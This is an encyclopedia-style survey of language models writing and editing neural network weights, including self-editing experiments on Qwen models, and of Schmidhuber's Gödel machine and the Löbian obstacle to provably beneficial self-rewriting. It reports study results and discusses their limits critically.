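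Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated this in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. The trained networks in the table had the same design as Astra's and 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

| Game | Trained network (MIT) | Astra's network (MIT) | Astra's networks (replication) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 25 | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 |
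| Asterix | 55 | 53 | 66 on average |
| Seaquest | 89 | 53 | 26 |

Astra's network has a large lead in Breakout mainly because the trained network did poorly. Goworek and colleagues point to an earlier study in which a well-tuned version of the same training method scored 679, though that study may have calculated scores differently.

Astra did more than reproduce a network from its training data. Goworek and colleagues asked it for networks to play two new versions of Breakout, one mirrored and one upside down. Those networks averaged 515 on both versions, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either.

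The Breakout network is a program written as weights. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and many of those are in the hundreds, so its units switch fully on or off. Two units track the ball's direction, four calculate where the ball will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle to that spot. The network ignores the bricks. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately translated the weights back into Python without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. A trained network would be much harder to translate, because nearly all its weights are in use and no single unit has such a clear role.

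Goworek and colleagues therefore describe the networks as compiled programs, by analogy with compilers, which translate code into instructions a processor can run. Language models wrote good Python programs for these games before they could write good networks. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, while its network scored about 31. Astra, released that September, writes networks that score half to two-thirds as high as its programs.

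Networks written from known rules can outperform trained ones. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models wrote networks for unpublished games, and these networks did better on new levels than networks of the same design trained on a few sample levels. The language models had the games' source code, which gave them information that the sample levels didn't contain. But these networks, too, only came close to the language models' own Python programs.

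Many tasks have no such rules to compile. For example, nobody can write down exactly which pixels make a handwritten 9. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a handwritten-digit classifier without giving it any images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. The same network reached 96.7% with ordinary training, and comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82.0%. Astra's networks recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s.

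This comparison is somewhat unfair to Astra, because the other two methods used 60,000 images. But Toumbourou (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* that Claude Fable 5.2 built its digit classifier from hand-crafted features, much as researchers did before deep learning, even when it could see its training accuracy and errors after each attempt.

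Astra used Python to write networks with 1.5 million weights for the board game Go, and did much better with feedback. The network it wrote without test runs won 26–43% of games against a trained network of the same size, while the one it wrote with 50 test runs won 70–79%. The test runs let Astra correct the design using the results of its own games, which looks more like a slow form of training than writing a program once.

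### Is this beyond human researchers?

Takehi and colleagues describe Astra's ability to read and write weights as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". They predict that language models will soon optimise networks by reasoning about the networks' weights, instead of using simple formulas such as Adam.

A day later, Goedecke (2026) objected in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent researcher would have fixed the Qwen model the same way. Comparing hidden states on two kinds of text and suppressing the difference is an established method called steering. Goedecke compares editing weights to editing a compiled program's machine code, which is possible but gives worse results than changing the source code and recompiling. For the same reason, Goedecke expects language models to speed up AI research by improving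 training rather than by editing weights directly.

The later studies support Goedecke's view of the method. Wang and colleagues show that Astra's edit is mathematically a special case of steering. Syed's results also support the view that ordinary training is usually better, at least for fixing this fault.

Evidence that Astra understands weights is also weaker than it first appeared. In the MIT study, Astra used more than 17,000 raw numbers, and no tools, to name the game that each of four trained networks played. But the inputs were labelled by role, such as "agent" or "obstacles", and Goedecke turned the first layer into pictures that make most of the games easy to recognise, using only three lines of code. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three less familiar games. Astra worked out where things were on the board but usually missed the rules, such as which action hits a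 mole in Whac-A-Mole.

Willison (2026) also stresses, in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, that reading raw weights like this is a different skill from editing a model with Python and repeated tests. A model that succeeds at such editing may not be able to read raw weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit may raise a benchmark score through search rather than understanding. Astra used both, finding u in 15 minutes through a sensible hypothesis about the cause of the loops and then searching for hours for the best way to apply it.

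Broader tests have been less encouraging than the Qwen result. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks in reading, writing and repairing weights. The best models could read small networks and write networks that control simple systems, but they could not reliably repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

None of this rules out the MIT prediction, since language models became much better at writing working networks between July and September 2026. A model also doesn't need to edit better than a human expert to be useful, because many copies can work at once. Cost is the greater difficulty. Goworek and colleagues suspect that running a leading language model for hours may cost more than training such small networks from scratch, which would make weight editing an expensive way to achieve self-improvement. Nobody has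 yet made the comparison for larger networks, which cost far more to train.

A feedback loop would also require a model to edit its own weights, as in the experiments by Fan and colleagues, so that improving the model could improve the editor. Astra instead edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, which got better at mathematics but is almost certainly too weak to edit other networks, while Astra's own weights stayed the same. In every run by Hu and colleagues, Astra started from the original Qwen weights, so no search could build on an earlier one.

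## Language models that edit their own weights

Self-rewriting is a form of weight-space programming in which a model edits its own weights. Fan and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model with 27 billion weights. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so no improved model edited itself again, although Fan and colleagues claim that the model keeps getting better over repeated sessions.

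### What happens in a session

Before a session, the model answers 256 practice problems and a program marks the answers. The model then receives the marked answers, instructions and three main tools:

- a Python session in which it can read its weights, calculate with them and save changed versions, but can't compute gradients
- 3,000 practice problems with reference answers
- 20 forward passes, each of which either generates up to 512 answers or returns the hidden states for up to 256 texts

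Most forward passes are used for paired tests, in which the edited and unedited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds. The model receives counts of how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Some chance remains, because two runs of the same weights can give different answers even with the same seeds.

The instructions gave Qwen3.5-27B a lot of help. They told it to look first at its wrong and unfinished answers, find what caused them, and keep an edit only if it worked on new problems. Two ready-made functions computed the difference between two groups of hidden states and removed a direction from a matrix. Astra had repaired the smaller Qwen model the same way. Qwen3.5-27B still had to choose which answers to compare, which layers to edit and how strongly to edit them.

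The editor runs on the unedited weights throughout the session, so an edit affects the test answers but not the editor's reasoning about what to try next. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-WSP* that the editor is in this sense a frozen copy.

### A first gain of one point

In the first session, answers were limited to 16,384 tokens. The model found that some of its answers reached a result and then repeated the same few sentences until they hit the limit. Its edit helped on ten looping problems it had picked but not on a broader set of 30, so it withdrew the edit.

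Fan and colleagues then lowered the token limit to 4,096, which made tests quicker and let the model run more of them. At this limit, 80.5% of the model's answers to the practice problems ran out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were right.

1. It compared the hidden states of finished and unfinished answers, and edited late layers, where they differed most. Most tests showed that these edits made things worse.
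2. It moved to layer 8 and computed the direction between the average hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers.
3. It removed 5% of this direction from the two matrices that produce the layer's output.
4. It tested the edit on 20, 30 and then 39 problems. The edited model did better each time, by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points, and the model submitted the edit.

Fan and colleagues tested the edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each and the limit restored to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. Only the edited model was right in 289 pairs of answers, and only the original was right in 247. If the edit did nothing, a gain at least this large would occur by chance 3.8% of the time. A test that also counted equally large losses would give roughly 8%, above the usual 5% threshold, so this is weak evidence that the edit helped.

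### Eight sessions and three submitted edits

Fan and colleagues next changed the procedure. The model could test up to four edits side by side and was instructed to test the parts of an edit separately. Before the model could submit an edit, a program tested the edit on 256 reserved problems at 4,096 tokens. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems | Decision | Change on 490 new problems |
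|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias +3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 points | Submitted | +0.5 points |
| 2 | One direction reversed in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3 and 4 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Decay rate raised in one layer | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 6 | Decay rate lowered in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 7 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Time-step bias +0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

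Unlike session 1's gain, the gains from sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance. The check on reserved problems poorly predicted the size of the gain. Session 8's edit turned out to be much better than session 1's, but the check gave the same result for both, perhaps because it used a lower token limit than the final evaluation.

The edit from session 8 makes the Gated DeltaNet layers forget faster. In these layers, the fraction of the fast-weight memory that survives each token is

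α = exp(−A · ln(1 + eˣ⁺ᵇ))

where x depends on the input, A is a trained decay rate, and b is the time-step bias. Suppose A = 1 and x + b = −3. Then α is 0.953, and about 38% of the old memory survives 20 tokens. Adding 0.5 to b lowers α to 0.924, and only 21% survives. The model's explanation was that its long reasoning would get stuck less if these layers forgot faster.

It added the same number to every time-step bias in the model, about 2,300 of its 27 billion weights. Unlike the edits of layers 8 and 63, this one didn't rely on a direction measured in the hidden states. A researcher who suspected the forgetting rate could have found the same edit by trying a few values.

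### Better reasoning or more finished answers?

An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, so a model can raise its score just by finishing more often. Fan and colleagues report how many answers ran out of tokens, so readers can calculate the accuracy of the finished ones.

| Weights | Ran out of tokens | Correct, all answers | Correct, finished answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 57.2% | 86% |
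| Session 2 edit | 28.8% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Session 8 edit | 26.1% | 63.8% | 86% |

With all three sets of weights, 86% of finished answers were correct, so essentially the whole gain came from finishing more answers. The additional finished answers may have been to harder problems, in which case reasoning could have improved slightly even though accuracy stayed the same, but the results can be explained without such an improvement.

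A higher token limit might have improved accuracy as much as the edit did. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so most of the unfinished ones were just long. On the 256 practice problems, raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens had increased accuracy from 18.8% to 61.7%. A further increase, which Fan and colleagues didn't test, would probably add less, but a gain of 6.6 points is plausible. Even if a higher limit worked as well, the edit would have the advantage of not needing more computation for each answer.

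Penalizing tokens the model has already used is another simple remedy for answers that do loop. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested this on a reasoning model with many of its weights removed. With the penalty, the model solved 86 problems, up from 71, and 25 answers were still looping at the token limit, down from 44. On another test the gain was too small to rule out chance. The paper argues that a method that changes weights has to beat a simple fix that leaves them unchanged. Fan and colleagues did not compare their edits with such a fix or with gradient training, which had produced most of Astra's gain on the smaller Qwen model in minutes.

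### Repairing a damaged copy

If an edit fails to improve an undamaged model, the editor may have missed a helpful change, or none may exist. Fan and colleagues therefore also tested the editor on a fault that they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random noise, with a spread 200 times that of the matrix's normal values. The damaged copy got every problem wrong. The editor ran on the undamaged weights but could read and test only the damaged copy. The researchers told it that some values were corrupted, but not which ones or how.

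The model eventually compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median size of that matrix's weights. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model then capped every weight in the damaged matrix, and in 19 healthy ones from the first layers, at 15 times the median. Fan and colleagues later tested the parts of the repair separately.

| Version of the model | Correct on 200 new problems |
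|---|---|
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| Model's full repair (20 matrices) | 33.0% |
| Repair of the damaged matrix only | 55.0% |
| Changes to the 19 healthy matrices only | 0.5% |
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |

The diagnosis was correct, but the unnecessary changes lowered the score by 22 points. The full repair also worked on images, even though the model had tested it only on text. Across six image benchmarks, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

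The repair didn't recover the lost values, since the repaired rows bear no resemblance to the originals. It was enough to stop the extreme values from disrupting everything else. This kind of damage is also unusually easy to find. Noise 20 or 60 times the normal spread had hardly affected accuracy, so Fan and colleagues had to use values so extreme that a simple statistic exposes them. A habit of writing overly long answers leaves no such obvious trace in the weights. The experiment is good evidence that the model can investigate a fault, but not that it can improve itself, because an undamaged editor only brought a broken copy partway back to normal.

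### Smaller models and the claim about scale

Fan and colleagues gave the same two tasks to Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, and none of them improved itself or repaired its damaged copy.

The 2-billion-weight model never edited its own weights. About 90% of its code failed, and at one point it wrote that it was a text model without actual weights. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights. The edited version solved nothing in any of 17 paired tests, yet the model kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end.

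The 9-billion-weight model also guessed at its edits, and it tested them only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't detect a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. During its repair session, its code printed a number for the damaged matrix that was about eight times as large as for any other matrix. This revealed which matrix was damaged, but the model didn't mention it.

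Fan and colleagues conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale. The pattern is clear, but it is based on one complete self-editing session for each smaller model. Those sessions used the 16,384-token limit, at which the largest model withdrew its own edit. All of the largest model's successful edits came from sessions with the lower limit, and the best two also used the later procedure. The smaller models were not tested with either. The largest model's advantage is more convincing in the repair task, where the conditions were the same at every size.

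Results from a single model family also can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the skills that come with it. The smaller models failed at writing working code, designing tests and acting on the results, and a small model trained well in these skills might do better. Ling and colleagues show how much the setup matters by having Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is smaller than any of the models above, edit itself without writing programs.

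1. The model sees a list of its layers, picks one, and then picks one or two blocks of weights.
2. It receives statistics about them, then chooses some entries and one of seven operations, such as multiplying them by a number.
3. A program tests the edit on two batches of 128 problems. It keeps the edit if neither batch gets worse and the total gain is at least three answers.

The best of 24 runs raised accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, from 11.8% to 61.0%. Six runs that Ling and colleagues chose in advance gained an average of 24.7 percentage points. As with Fan and colleagues' edits, almost all the newly correct answers were to problems the original model had not finished answering.

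However, the small model showed little understanding of its edits. When the layers were listed in order, 62% of its edits were in the first one, but that layer got only 2.9% when the order was random. In the 61.0% run, the model copied a number from the statistics and gave an explanation that contradicted the edit. Its explanation for another successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a practice answer.

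A small model can improve itself if a program tests and selects the edits, but this doesn't show that the model understands its weights. On GSM8K, with a random list of weights and smaller test batches, random edits did as well as the model's (the best runs scored 32.8% and 31.9%, respectively). On MATH-500, however, the model reached 17.3%, while random search with the same number of edits found no improvement.

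### Did the 27-billion-weight model keep getting better?

Fan and colleagues ran eight consecutive sessions that differed only in their random seeds, so the sessions were separate attempts at the same task. Each edit changed the original weights and replaced the previous edit. The accuracy of the latest submitted edit rose from 57.8% to 61.3% and then 63.8%, and Fan and colleagues write that the model's accuracy "only rises". In one version of the abstract they describe each edit as "improving on the last", but in another they write, more accurately, that each replaces the last.

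The procedure did not ensure that accuracy would rise from one edit to the next, because the final check compared each edit with the original model rather than with the edit already in use. If session 8 had come first, sessions 1 and 2 would still have submitted their edits, and accuracy would have fallen. Three different results in random order will form a rising sequence one time in six.

Fan and colleagues report no sessions after the eighth. Two sessions under an earlier version of the procedure had submitted nothing. For future work, the researchers suggest letting the edited model run the next session. They didn't combine the edits from sessions 2 and 8 to test whether the gains add together.

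### Repeated rounds of self-editing

Gains from successful edits could add up over rounds, or an edit in one round could make the model better at editing itself in the next. Open-ended self-improvement would need the second effect.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, ran repeated rounds with Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size. In each round:

1. The current model answers 500 new problems, four times each, and can study its answers.
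2. In eight separate sessions, it writes a program that builds a low-rank change to its own weights, without gradients.
3. Another program tests all eight changes on a fixed set of 500 problems that the model never sees.
4. The change with the largest gain becomes part of the weights, and the new model starts the next round. If no change helps, the weights stay as they are.

| Model | Accuracy on the selection problems | Gain in that round |
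|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.95% | – |
| After round 1 | 75.15% | +1.20 points |
| After round 2 | 75.65% | +0.50 |
| After round 3 | 75.75% | +0.10 |
| After round 4 | 76.45% | +0.70 |
| After round 5 | 76.45% | 0 |

On 500 other problems not used in the selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. This suggests that small edits can accumulate, but the evidence is weak. When Fan and colleagues measured their edits on about as many problems, with twice as many answers to each, the margin of error was about 1.5 points either way. Every gain in the table is smaller than that, as is the gain on the other problems. Picking the best of eight changes also favours lucky results, and the selection used the same 500 problems in all five rounds.

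The gains also got smaller overall, and in round 5 none of the eight changes helped. Zhang and Li nevertheless conclude that the edited model remains an effective editor. To test whether it had become a better editor, they would have needed to compare its edits with the original model's edits to the same weights. Later editors could also read the programs and scores from earlier rounds, so a late success could come from those records rather than from better weights.

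Ling and colleagues did make this comparison in their small model, using the random list. In some runs, they kept the editor's weights fixed and applied the edits only to the copy that solved problems. On average, these runs did about as well as runs that edited the editor too, so editing the editor brought no clear benefit.

They also continued their most successful runs for longer. The best model for GSM8K rose from 28.7% to 62.2% over eight more rounds, but these rounds used the ordered list, and a run from the original weights had already reached 61.0% with that list. On MATH-500, the best model reached 32.2%, compared with 24.7% for the best run from the original weights, so some gains accumulated. More typical runs stalled when continued. Of three MATH-500 runs chosen in advance, one gained three points over its last eight rounds, one ended where it had started, and one fell from 28.4%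 to 23.4%.

In both studies, the programs selected edits that improved mathematics scores and did not reward an edit for making the next edit better. A model that finishes more of its reasoning might still become a better editor as a side effect, because long editing sessions also have token limits. Neither study tested this separately.

Testing on a limited number of problems also lets bad edits through. When Ling and colleagues used batches of 32 problems, accuracy on separate validation problems fell in more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit. With batches of 128, this still happened in a third of such rounds on the MATH problems. If each round builds on the last, these bad edits remain in the model that makes the next edit.

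## The Gödel machine: self-rewriting that must be proved beneficial

A self-modifying program can keep out bad edits by requiring a proof, instead of a test score, before it adopts a change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The design isn't specific to neural networks, but such a machine could rewrite a network's weights.

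### A problem solver and a proof searcher

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can use any existing learning method. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. A rewrite can replace either program or both.

Proofs start from axioms, which the machine stores as part of its software. Besides standard mathematics and probability theory, they describe:

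- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next
- the cost of each instruction, and which inputs count as reward
- the environment, as far as people know in advance how it will respond to the machine's outputs
- the machine's initial program
- the utility function, which is usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime

A program can contain a complete description of itself without storing an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. Quines, which Chang and Lipson imitated with a neural network, do this by storing a template from which they rebuild their full text.

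Each line that the proof searcher adds to a proof must be an axiom, a conclusion that follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or an observation of what the machine's memory contains at a certain time. So if the axioms are true, every line is true. Schmidhuber included observations partly because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it will output.

### The target theorem

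The search succeeds when a proof ends in a statement of this form, called the target theorem:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

Here u is the expected total reward from t₁ to the end of the machine's lifetime, T:

u = E[r(t₁) + r(t₁ + 1) + … + r(T)]

On the left, the new program takes over at t₁, while on the right the old program continues running and searching for other rewrites. The theorem refers to a particular time because the search takes time, and a switch that would have helped earlier might no longer help.

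1. The proof searcher proposes a new program and proves the target theorem for some future time t₁.
2. A checking routine makes sure that t₁ has not already passed.
3. The routine changes one bit of memory, the switch bit, from 0 to 1 and waits until t₁.
4. The new program takes over. It can rewrite all of the software, including the axioms, the proof searcher and the checking routine.

The original software can change the switch bit only through a proof, so the first rewrite needs one. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the result scores higher under the old function.

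### A provably better sorting routine

Suppose the problem solver earns one unit of reward for each list of 1,000 numbers it sorts. It uses selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and always makes 499,500 comparisons. The proof searcher proposes merge sort, which sorts small pieces, then merges them, and makes at most 8,977 comparisons. For simplicity, assume that each comparison takes one step and the rest of the sorting takes none. The machine has 10 million steps left, and installing the new routine takes 1,000.

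1. The machine proves, by induction on the length of the list, that merge sort always sorts correctly.
2. It derives the number of comparisons that each routine makes.
3. It calculates that selection sort would finish 20 more lists, while merge sort would finish at least 1,113.
4. It compares switching now with waiting for something even better. The new program keeps the proof searcher, so the machine could still adopt a faster routine later. Waiting would pay only if a faster routine turned up within about the next thousand steps, and the machine can rule this out if any such proof takes longer than that to write down.

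The first three steps are ordinary computer science, and the proof needs no data, because merge sort works on every possible list. The machine doesn't have to calculate the exact utilities, only to show which is larger. Schmidhuber gives the example of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast, and writes that it may be easy to prove that this is worth the short time the change takes.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

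Methods that improve one step at a time can get stuck, because a change that helps now may prevent a better one later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rules this out for any rewrite that a Gödel machine adopts.

Suppose rewrite A would raise expected utility from 100 to 110 but prevent rewrite B, which the proof searcher would find an hour later and which would raise it to 150. The utility of not switching to A is 150, because it includes the later switch to B. The target theorem for A would state that 110 is greater than 150, which a system that proves only true statements can't prove. If A doesn't prevent B, the machine can adopt A now and B later.

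The same reasoning applies when the machine changes how it modifies itself. The utility of a new program depends on everything it will do, including its own later rewrites, so one proof accounts for all of them. In meta-learning, by contrast, improving each loop requires another loop above it.

"Optimal" here means only that switching now is better than continuing one particular search. The theorem doesn't show that the new program is the best possible one, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite. If the most rewarding course is to repeat one simple action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time, which would be optimal but would also end its self-improvement.

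Schmidhuber states the theorem for any consistent set of axioms, meaning one that never leads to a contradiction. But the guarantee requires the axioms to be true, and consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. In the sorting example, the axioms treat writing to memory as taking no steps. Suppose each write actually takes 100 steps. Merge sort writes about 10,000 numbers per list and selection sort at most about 2,000, so merge sort would need about 1 million steps and selection sort no more than 0.7 million. The machine's proof in favour of merge sort would still follow from its axioms, even though merge sort would be slower.

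### Proving that new weights will help

A change to a neural network's weights is much harder to prove beneficial. A network only does arithmetic, so a Gödel machine could prove what the changed network outputs for any particular input, if necessary by running it. But the benefit also depends on which inputs the network will receive in future, and arithmetic doesn't determine those.

For example, Qwen3.5-27B's best edit of its own weights raised its accuracy on 490 new problems. A Gödel machine could use such a result as an observation in a proof. To conclude that the edit raises expected utility, it would also need an axiom about future problems, such as that they will come from the same source as the 490. Most of the remaining proof could then be statistical. Without such an axiom, the machine could not rule out that the edit helps on these problems and does harm on all others.

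A proof can therefore include test results, but whoever writes the axioms must still decide how far those results apply to new cases. That question has a mathematical answer for a merge sort routine, but it is usually the main uncertainty for a network.

### Useful rewrites that have no proof

Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then some true statements can't be proved from it. Suppose a Gödel machine's problem solver spends half its time checking for a special case that never arises, so deleting the check would double its speed. If "this case never arises" is one of the unprovable truths, the machine may have to keep the check.

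Rice's theorem, a related result, shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies the theorem to self-improvement and concludes that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible rewrite, whether the new program will reach a given level of performance.

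Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will ignore improvements it can't prove beneficial, but replies that people couldn't prove them either. He adds that Rice's theorem is about infinite classes of cases, whereas a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Both points are fair, but engineers adopt changes without proof because they worked in tests, and researchers have improved learned optimizers and edited weights the same way. A Gödel machine without suitable axioms about the future would have to reject most of these changes.

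### The cost of searching for proofs

Schmidhuber's proof searcher tries out small proof-writing programs, which he calls proof techniques. Each technique w has a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter techniques. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. Each new phase allows more techniques and more time for each.

If a technique needs f steps to write its proof, the whole search takes roughly f / P(w) steps. P(w) doesn't depend on how difficult the task is, so the search time grows with difficulty no faster than the technique's own running time. In this sense the search is as efficient as possible. But 1/P(w) can be enormous. Suppose the programming language has ten instructions and the technique is 30 instructions long, so P(w) = 10⁻³⁰. Even if the technique needs only 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10³³ steps.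 A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need more than 30 million years.

Earlier designs by Marcus Hutter also searched for proofs, but with a fixed search procedure. Schmidhuber estimates that such designs are typically slower by constant factors far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could remove much of this delay by rewriting its proof searcher, but the original searcher must first find the rewrite. To speed up the search, he suggests that people could supply useful theorems as extra axioms, though he leaves open which ones, and that the searcher could spend half its time building on techniques that have already worked.

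A language model could also search for proofs. Language models find proofs far more efficiently than blind enumeration does, and in *Propose, Solve, Verify* one proved its own Rust programs correct. The optimality theorem holds for any proof searcher, so it would still apply. But the target theorem compares a rewrite with continuing the search, so the machine would have to prove something about what a network with billions of weights would find next. This is much harder than analysing a simple enumeration.

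### Describing the environment

Faster search wouldn't help if the axioms contained too little information about the world. The weakest environment axioms Schmidhuber lists assume only that the world's behaviour follows probabilities a computer could calculate, while the strongest assume that the world develops in a completely predictable way. Stronger axioms support more proofs, because they rule out more worlds in which a given rewrite would do harm, but they are also more likely to be false.

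Some decisions need little knowledge. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. An agent that wants to avoid hunger can prove that it should leave now, without first working out the best route. But even this short proof depends on axioms about opening hours and walking time.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a more general difficulty. Traditional theories of rational action treat an agent as separate from its environment and able to model it in every detail. A real agent is part of its environment, so any model it uses must fit inside the world it models and must leave things out. The Gödel machine partly addresses this, since its axioms cover its own hardware and software, but the main design assumes that the hardware never makes mistakes. Schmidhuber acknowledges that real hardware does, and suggests a version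 in which statements are true only with a certain probability.

### The Löbian obstacle

Even a machine with true axioms and unlimited time may be unable to approve a successor that reasons the same way. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to the most straightforward design.

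Löb's theorem applies to any system S of axioms and rules that includes arithmetic. If S proves "if S proves P, then P is true", then S also proves P. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves P, then P is true".
2. Add "P is false" to S as an extra axiom. The enlarged system proves that S does not prove P.
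3. If S does not prove P, then adding "P is false" can't cause a contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent.
5. Since "P is false" leads to a contradiction, S proves P.

Let P be the statement 0 = 1. If S is consistent, it can't prove P, so by Löb's theorem it also can't prove "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". S therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

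This matters for a program that acts only after proving, in S, that an action serves its goal. Suppose it could switch to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses S. The program can prove that the successor will take only actions that S proves to be good. But to conclude that these actions are good, it also needs to prove that whatever S proves is true. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this for a particular action only if S already proves that the action is good. The program would therefore have to check all the successor's possible actions in advance, which would leave little point in building a successor that can find better ones.

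A program can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let S₁ be S plus the axiom that everything S proves is true, and let S₂ and S₃ each add the same kind of axiom about the system before. A program that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, which can approve one that uses S₁, which can approve one that uses S. The chain ends after these three rewrites, and each program can prove less than the one before, so this approach doesn't suit open-ended self-improvement.

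### Schmidhuber's position

*Gödel Machines* appeared ten years before the Löbian obstacle had a name, but it addresses a similar worry, that later rewrites might undo the benefit of the first. Schmidhuber replies that a proof of the target theorem already takes all later rewrites into account. This is correct once such a proof exists, but the Löbian obstacle is a reason to doubt that the machine can find one.

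His example of speeding up the proof searcher illustrates the difficulty. A faster searcher is useful because the machine will adopt good rewrites sooner, but if the system could prove false statements, the machine would also adopt bad ones sooner. To show that the speed-up helps, the machine seems to need the statement that, by Löb's theorem, it cannot prove. The sorting rewrite is less affected because most of its benefit comes from sorting lists, not from later proofs.

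The obstacle is consistent with the optimality theorem, which applies only to rewrites that the machine has proved useful. Schmidhuber never claimed that the machine could always prove another rewrite useful. But the rewrites it can't prove useful seem to include those most important for self-improvement, the ones that make the machine better at finding further rewrites.

### Ways round the obstacle

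Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the shrinking chain, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a method in the proof-checking program HOL4 for inferring that a statement is true from the fact that HOL4's logic proves it. They intended it for verifying systems that replace themselves. The method doesn't violate Löb's theorem because it assumes that certain extremely large infinite sets exist, which HOL4's logic can't prove.

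Another approach is to give up certainty. A program that considers its own reasoning 99% reliable doesn't need to prove that it is always right. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. A standard Gödel machine doesn't benefit automatically, because it has to prove its target theorem by ordinary logic, even though the theorem is about an expected value.

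Zhang and colleagues propose that a program should simulate a successor for a limited number of steps and trust it approximately over that period. This makes the evaluation computable, but the program no longer has a guarantee about what happens afterwards. Limiting the length of proofs alone is also not enough, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

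### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on an implementation of the Gödel machine in 2011 and 2012. They built a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can run a Gödel machine written in self-referential code, and described how different kinds of proof search would lead to different versions. They studied how a program can inspect and change its own code while it runs, but did not demonstrate a machine that had improved itself.

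Zhang and colleagues say the Gödel machine is notoriously difficult to implement because it must store both its working code and a description of that code, so every new function has to appear twice. This seems a minor problem, because a program can generate the description automatically. The difficulty more likely comes from the computation that proof search requires and the lack of good axioms describing the environment.

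In *2006* (2007), a paper on the history and future of AI, Schmidhuber wrote that universal methods such as the Gödel machine were not yet practical because they might need a large amount of computation at the start. He also asked whether practical Gödel machines would set off runaway self-improvement around 2031.

### Extending the guarantee to other programs

Zhang and colleagues proved that the optimality guarantee also applies to a class of what they call introspective programs. Such a program works in rounds:

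1. It reconstructs its own source code.
2. It simulates that code for a limited number of steps.
3. It evaluates the result.
4. It outputs modified code, which runs in the next round.

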